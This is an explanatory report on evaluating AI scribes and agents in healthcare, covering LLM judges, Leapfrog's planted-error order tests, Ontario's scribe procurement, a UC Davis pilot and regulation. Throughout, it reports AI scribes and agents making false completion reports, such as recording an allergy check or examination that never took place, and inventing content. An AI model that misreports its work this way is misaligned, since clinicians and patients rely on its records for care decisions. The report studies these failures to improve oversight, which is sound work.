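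If 1% of runs are faulty, a judge with the same detection rate would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of correct runs for half of its warnings to be true. To be reasonably confident that it meets this limit, a hospital would need to test it on about 350 correct runs and get no false alarms. The hospital's own past runs are the best source, provided somebody has verified them.

### Judges that miss what a note leaves out

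LLM judges can also compare an AI scribe's note with the transcript of the consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested them on 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The error was an added or altered statement in 202 copies and a removed fact in the other 298.

The researchers had first considered using clinicians' own notes from public collections as the answer key. They audited 98 of these notes, and every one had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. The average was 7 per note in one collection and nearly 11 in the other. They repaired the notes before planting errors in them.

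Fox and colleagues also use the name "paired discrimination", but their scale is different. Their score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note worse than the clean one, with ties counted as half, so guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the score equals 0.5 + Δ/2, so a Δ of 0.75 becomes 0.875.

The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts. Some therefore did no better than chance on missing facts, even with a clean version of the note for comparison.

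In a clinic, the judge has to assess a single note with no clean version to compare it with. The design that scored best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other designs flagged at least 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged about 32% of the clean ones.

According to Fox and colleagues, the weakness arises because a missing fact leaves no text to examine, whereas the judge can compare an invented sentence with the transcript. In their remedy, the judge first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then looks for each one in the note. One version, which uses several separate steps, detected 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. Another, which does everything in a single request, detected 36.9% and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. Detection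 improved, but both versions still missed most of the notes with a missing fact. They also failed when a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only one mention.

Judges are better at catching errors like false completions, where the false statement is in the note, than at catching omissions. If a scribe writes "Allergy check done, none known" after a visit in which nobody mentioned allergies, a judge can search the transcript for any mention of them. If Mrs Hale described her penicillin reaction and the scribe left it out, the same judge would probably pass the note. A message such as "No problems found" would then suggest to the doctor that the note had been checked for missing allergies. Software that displays a judge's verdict should list the kinds of error the judge looked for.

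Even for statements on the page, the scores for pairs overstate how well the judges would work in use. Fox and colleagues ran the best of the eight designs on separate medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. It flagged 51.3% of the texts with an error and 10% of those without one. The judge had no transcript for these texts, so it might do better on a scribe's note.

The settings that worked on the planted errors also didn't carry over to real notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to adjust the judge on its own notes before relying on it. The results call for some caution because the researchers' company sells evaluation tools. A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step version and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the step-by-step version every time without knowing which judge had given which verdict.

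### Unsafe test orders in live hospital systems

Hospitals were testing their ordering software with planted errors long before they had AI agents. The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that large employers and other buyers of health care founded in 2000, has included such a test in its hospital survey since 2008. Almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024, according to Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. The test works like this:

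1. The hospital receives 10 to 14 fictitious patients, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, and enters them in its live record system.
2. A doctor or other prescriber enters a set of test orders for these patients, many of them dangerous.
3. The prescriber writes down any warning that appears and reports it to Leapfrog through an online form.
4. The score is the number of orders that produced the correct warning, divided by the number of test orders that the hospital's system allowed the prescriber to enter.

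Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes it harder to prepare answers in advance. The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) describes eight categories of orders. Seven contain orders that should trigger advice or a warning, such as a tenfold overdose or potassium for a patient whose potassium is already high. The eighth contains harmless drug combinations that should not trigger one. Software that warned about everything would do badly on this category, so it serves a similar purpose to the correct originals in a paired test.

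The hospital reports its own warnings, so it could falsely report that a check worked. To guard against this, Leapfrog includes some orders that should not produce a warning in any system. A hospital that reports a warning for one of these orders can have its result published as "Incomplete Evaluation", and it then has to wait 120 days to try again. This should catch a hospital that reports a warning for every order, but it would not catch one that falsely reports a warning only for an overdose.

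Results have improved a great deal. In the first round, from June 2008 to January 2010, the systems of 214 hospitals missed half of the routine unsafe orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones (Leapfrog Group, 2010). In 2025, 90% of hospitals met the Leapfrog Group's standard, up from 66% in 2018, according to its *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026).

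Under the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the standard if prescribers enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders by computer and the system warns about at least 60% of the unsafe test orders. A hospital can therefore pass even if its system gives no warning for up to 40% of those test orders. Co and colleagues put recent average scores at about 75%. Leapfrog changed the test's content and scoring in 2020, so the rise from 66% to 90% may not all be due to better software. The test does not show how well alerts work at the 450 hospitals that did not take part in Leapfrog's 2024 or 2025 surveys.

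Co and colleagues also examined where the warnings are lost. Hospitals usually buy the rules behind their drug alerts as a commercial database. The researchers tested one, Medi-Span, before installation and with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Among 358 hospitals that used it, the average score was 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019. Individual hospitals' scores in 2018 ranged from 24.2% to 100%.

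The gap was widest for warnings that depend on facts about the patient. In 2018 the product caught every test order for a drug unsuitable for the patient's age, while the hospitals caught 22% on average. For drugs unsuitable because of a diagnosis, the product caught 100% and the hospitals 36.1%. The make of the record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals. The researchers conclude that how each hospital set up the product mattered far more.

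The comparison is a little unfair to the hospitals. No hospital would want every possible alert, because doctors would soon click past all of them. The comparison did not count needless warnings, so the 94% is a detection rate without a false-alarm rate, like the figure that made Mohammadi's small model look good. Two of the researchers also work for the company that sells Medi-Span. Still, hospitals caught only 81.2% of the potentially fatal orders in 2018, and it is hard to believe that they meant to switch off the other warnings. A buyer who saw the product's own score would have learned very little about which warnings a doctor at a particular hospital would see.

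A hospital that takes the test once a year could have a broken alert for months before the next test. Leapfrog has dropped allergy alerts from the scored categories because hospitals had done consistently well on them since 2018. That makes sense for comparing hospitals, but a hospital should keep testing its own allergy alerts, since a software update could still break them.

The test patients' allergies are already in the record, so the test measures only whether the software acts on a recorded allergy. Mrs Hale's allergy was missing from her record, so her hospital could have scored 100% and still ordered her a penicillin.

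A hospital could adapt the method to look for false entries. It could create a test patient with no potassium result on file, ask its agent to review the patient's potassium and replace it if low, and see whether the agent reports that there is no result. Then it could add a result and repeat the task. An agent that reports "potassium reviewed" both times has given a false report in the first run. The hospital would also find out whether its checker had flagged that report.

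## What buyers and regulators require

The best time to find out whether software makes false reports is before buying it, when a hospital can still choose another product. Ontario's government tested AI scribes before approving them for the province's doctors, but gave the results very little weight in its decision.

### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, keeps a list of approved scribes for healthcare providers who want to buy one. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the agency chose them. Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements. The agency then gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the scribes' notes.

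Scribes from all 20 approved vendors made errors in their notes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 left key details about the patient's mental health out of at least one note.

Some of the inventions were false completions. One example was "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A later doctor would think someone had looked for a lump. Other notes suggested therapy referrals or blood tests that the recordings didn't mention. These are invented plans rather than false completions, but a colleague might still assume that the referral was under way. The Auditor General does not say how many of the nine vendors made each kind of error.

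The agency scored vendors out of 530 points:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the agency's contract unchanged | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
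| Total | 530 | 405 |

Vendors needed 371 points to win approval, with no minimum score for accuracy. The average approved vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed with 393 points.

The test was also too small to show that a scribe was safe. A scribe that invents something in a quarter of its notes has a 56% chance of inventing nothing in a test of two recordings. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times. If a vendor made three drafts of each note and sent the cleanest, the same scribe would have a 97% chance of appearing to invent nothing. The Auditor General did not find that any vendor did this, but recommended live demonstrations in future.

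Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. It did agree to set minimum scores in future, but said these were meant to emphasise security and privacy, without mentioning accuracy.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, defended the government by telling reporters that the errors came from the testing phase and that doctors "oversee every aspect of it", according to an article on Mondaq. Officials added that they had no reports of patient harm from the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes. The explanation that the errors came from testing would be more reassuring if the agency had rejected products because of them. Reports of harm also depend on somebody recognising that a scribe caused it.

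Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors should review each note, but they did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. The Auditor General wants vendors to add a compulsory confirmation, and Supply Ontario will look into whether this is feasible. A confirmation would make it clear who is responsible, but doctors could get used to ticking it without reviewing the note. Mrs Hale's admitting doctor, who signed her note with six patients waiting, would probably have ticked "I have reviewed this note" as well.

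The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research group, notes that the Auditor General follows up on recommendations after two and five years, so the first follow-up is due in about 2028.

### A hospital's own pilot

A hospital can learn more from a trial with its own patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes one that University of California, Davis Health ran in July and August 2024. The 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The organisers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356.

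The physicians looked for omissions, inventions, bias and misused information (real information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person). They rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). They found omissions in 18% of drafts, inventions in 11.5%, misused information in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5.

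Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, and the physicians usually did it on the day of the visit. Other hospitals could easily copy this method, but they should change the form if they want to find false completions. An invented chest examination would count as an invention, while a planned ECG recorded as done might count as misused information, so hospitals can't tell from the totals how many drafts reported a check that never happened.

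The harm ratings can also hide these errors. In one draft, the scribe recorded advice about substance abuse that the clinician had not given, and the physician rated the potential harm as 0. The next clinician might read the note and skip that advice, thinking the patient has already had it. The published error counts include only errors rated 1 to 5, so this draft appears to have counted as free of inventions. A hospital could fix both problems by adding one question to the form: "Does this draft report an examination, test, question or advice that did not take place?"

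Small samples are poor at finding rare errors. If a share *p* of notes contains a particular error, reviewers notice a share *s* of those errors, and they rate *n* notes, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a random sample of 356 notes.

| Notes with the error | Expected among 7,545 notes | Chance of finding one if reviewers notice every error | If they notice half |
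|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75 | 97% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 or 8 | 30% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | 3% | 2% |

A sample this size usually reveals common faults, such as a scribe that often leaves out medication changes. It would probably miss a false allergy line that appears in one note in a thousand. Even if reviewers noticed every error and found no false allergy lines in 356 notes, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%, or about 63 of the 7,545 notes. They would need to read about 3,000 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand error.

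A hospital could use software to search all its notes for contradictions, such as a physical examination recorded in a telephone appointment, instead of having clinicians read thousands of notes at random. Clinicians could then read the flagged notes, plus a small random sample to look for errors that the search does not cover.

The trial's organisers also propose tracking how much physicians edit. On average, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words, and a rise in unedited notes could be an early sign that physicians have stopped reading them. It could also mean that the drafts have improved, so the hospital would have to check some of those notes against other evidence. According to a company statement quoted by HealthDay (2026), Abridge monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after releasing a model. All of these depend on clinicians noticing the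 errors.

A pilot also tests only one version of the software. Hospitals should repeat at least part of the pilot after each major update, and contracts should require vendors to announce updates in advance.

### Which products are medical devices

Medical devices have to meet legal safety requirements, and their makers must report serious incidents to the regulator. Whether these rules apply to an AI scribe depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do.

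The Auditor General of Ontario cited the UK as a good example because NHS England's guidance of April 2025 told NHS organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. The UK took a different position eleven weeks after the Ontario report, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2026) published guidance on 29 July confirming that scribes are not medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or prevention are devices, and so are those that place orders without a clinician's review.

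Under this guidance, an agent that orders Mrs Hale's potassium by itself is a device, but the scribe that wrote "Allergy check done, none known" is not, because a clinician is supposed to review its note. The classification therefore relies on clinicians' sign-off, which often fails to catch errors.

The change may matter less for accuracy than it seems to. Makers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance, so registration never meant that the MHRA had compared a scribe's notes with real consultations. But registration did give the MHRA a formal role when something went wrong.

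The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice* argues that AI scribes do more than transcribe, because they select what is important enough to include. It also warns that two similar products could fall under different rules because their makers market them differently. This is a problem for buyers, because a note that records an examination that never happened is just as dangerous however the product is marketed.

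According to techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement by the technology industry's trade body, NHS buyers can still insist on device registration. The guidance also asks NHS boards to make sure there is clinical oversight, staff training and a way to spot new functions that could change a product's legal status. For example, if an update adds an ordering feature to a hospital's scribe, the scribe may become a medical device.

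In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the Food and Drug Administration's definition of a device, including some patient-record software and decision support that lets a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. A scribe that only drafts notes will usually fall outside device regulation, but an agent that acts before anyone reviews its work would be much harder to fit into these exemptions. The May 2026 HealthDay article quotes Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the American hospital group MedStar Health, as saying that no federal safeguard exists for vetting scribes.

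Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, took a similar position in 2025. It counts software as a medical device if the software adds its own diagnosis or treatment recommendation, but not if it only turns a conversation into a written record. None of the three approaches requires anyone to test whether an ordinary scribe records examinations that never happened.

### Reporting errors after they happen

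If a scribe is not a medical device, its maker has no duty under device law to report a serious incident. The hospital's own reporting system then matters more, and it depends on staff realising that the software was involved.

Suppose Mrs Hale reacts to the penicillin. Staff would probably report it as a drug reaction or a prescribing mistake. An investigator who opened her record would find an allergy line in a note signed by a doctor, and might conclude that the doctor forgot to ask. To trace the error to the scribe, the investigator would need the original draft and a record of which lines the software wrote. Hospitals should keep both, along with the software's version number, so they can search for the same false line in other patients' notes.

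Buyers and regulators should accept reports of errors that harmed nobody. A doctor who deletes an examination the AI invented before signing the note prevents any harm, but another doctor may miss the same error the next day. If only injuries are reported, the hospital learns about the error after a patient has been hurt.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, monitor its quality after deployment and report safety events confidentially to independent organisations. It is voluntary. It also covers AI of every kind, so a hospital could follow it closely without checking whether its AI reports safety checks that were not done.

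Reporting may become more important in the UK. A national commission on AI in healthcare published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the MHRA has accepted all of them. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists stronger checks on products already in use and a culture of safety and reporting among the agency's priorities. The law has not changed yet, and the reforms mainly concern medical devices, so it is unclear how much they will affect ordinary scribes.

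### The American rules for record software

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records. It is voluntary for developers, but healthcare providers need certified software to avoid lower payments from Medicare. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 requirements. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) lists usability testing, in which developers test their products with clinicians, among those to be removed completely. ONC also proposed dropping "model cards", which tell clinicians how a developer built and tested an AI tool.

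ONC adopted a narrower version on 28 October 2026, with an effective date of 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that the final rule removes 14 requirements and revises seven. Three of the changes affect how much buyers will know about a product's safety:

- Developers no longer have to carry out and report formal usability tests. They only have to attest that they meet the requirement for safe design.
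- Developers no longer have to supply model cards or meet the risk-management requirements for predictive tools.
- Developers no longer submit plans for testing their products in real use, and have to report results only for certain data-exchange functions.

The rule also deletes a specific reference to checking for drug interactions and allergies, although decision support must still be able to use medication and allergy data. The deletion gives hospitals another reason to test their allergy alerts, though it does not mean the alerts will stop working.

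Losing these requirements affects false completions mostly indirectly. Usability testing can reveal a confusing medication list, and a model card can show how a developer evaluated its tool, but neither required anyone to compare a scribe's note with the consultation, so the old rules would not have caught Mrs Hale's false allergy line. But the new rule lets a developer simply state that it has met the requirement instead of providing test results, which leaves buyers with less evidence that the work was done.

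Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that many commenters expected healthcare providers to take on the burden of verifying features and negotiating for them in contracts. A hospital that wants test results or a model card will now have to ask for them before signing.

### Who should do the testing

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulation takes up time developers could spend improving their products. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that lower barriers will increase competition and give providers more choice. HealthDay quotes Ryan Howells, whose consulting firm advises digital health companies, as calling federal regulations "the single biggest inhibitor to true clinical innovation". Regulators also say that few clinicians used the model cards.

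Will Falk, a Canadian health policy specialist, makes a different argument in the Mondaq article. He notes that the industry has long known that scribes from 2024 invented content, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". He also fears that without an official programme, doctors would turn to unsupervised consumer tools. That risk is a good reason to have an approved list, but it doesn't justify giving accuracy 20 points out of 530.

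Local testing also checks the product under the hospital's own settings, which an outside laboratory cannot see. Leapfrog's results showed that the same drug-alert product worked very differently from one hospital to another.

Supporters of outside requirements argue that hospitals cannot easily find out some things about AI tools for themselves. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the AI transparency requirements. Jennifer Holloman of the association, quoted by HealthDay, says hospitals have struggled with the "black box nature" of some AI tools. Even the developers' trade group, whose members disagreed about model cards, thought companies should be open about the data their AI uses. The Royal College of Physicians warns that weak rules now could lead to lost public confidence and harsher restrictions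 after an accident.

An outside body could test every AI scribe on the same few hundred staged consultations, including telephone calls and visits where nobody asks about allergies, and publish the results by product. Each hospital could then test its own templates and settings. ONC's certification programme has never compared products this way, and few hospitals have the staff to do so alone.

HealthDay describes a study of 11 AI scribes that the US veterans' health system was considering for a pilot. Across five simulated scenarios, the scribes wrote worse notes than humans did. The study improved on Ontario's test by including a human comparison. But the researchers did not name the vendors, for "contractual reasons", so other hospitals can't use the results to choose between products.

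Buyers could use their contracts to make rare errors easier to find. If twenty hospitals using the same version of an AI scribe each checked 150 random notes, they would have 3,000 between them, enough for a good chance of finding an error that occurs once in a thousand notes. Every contract would have to let the hospital share its findings and name the product.
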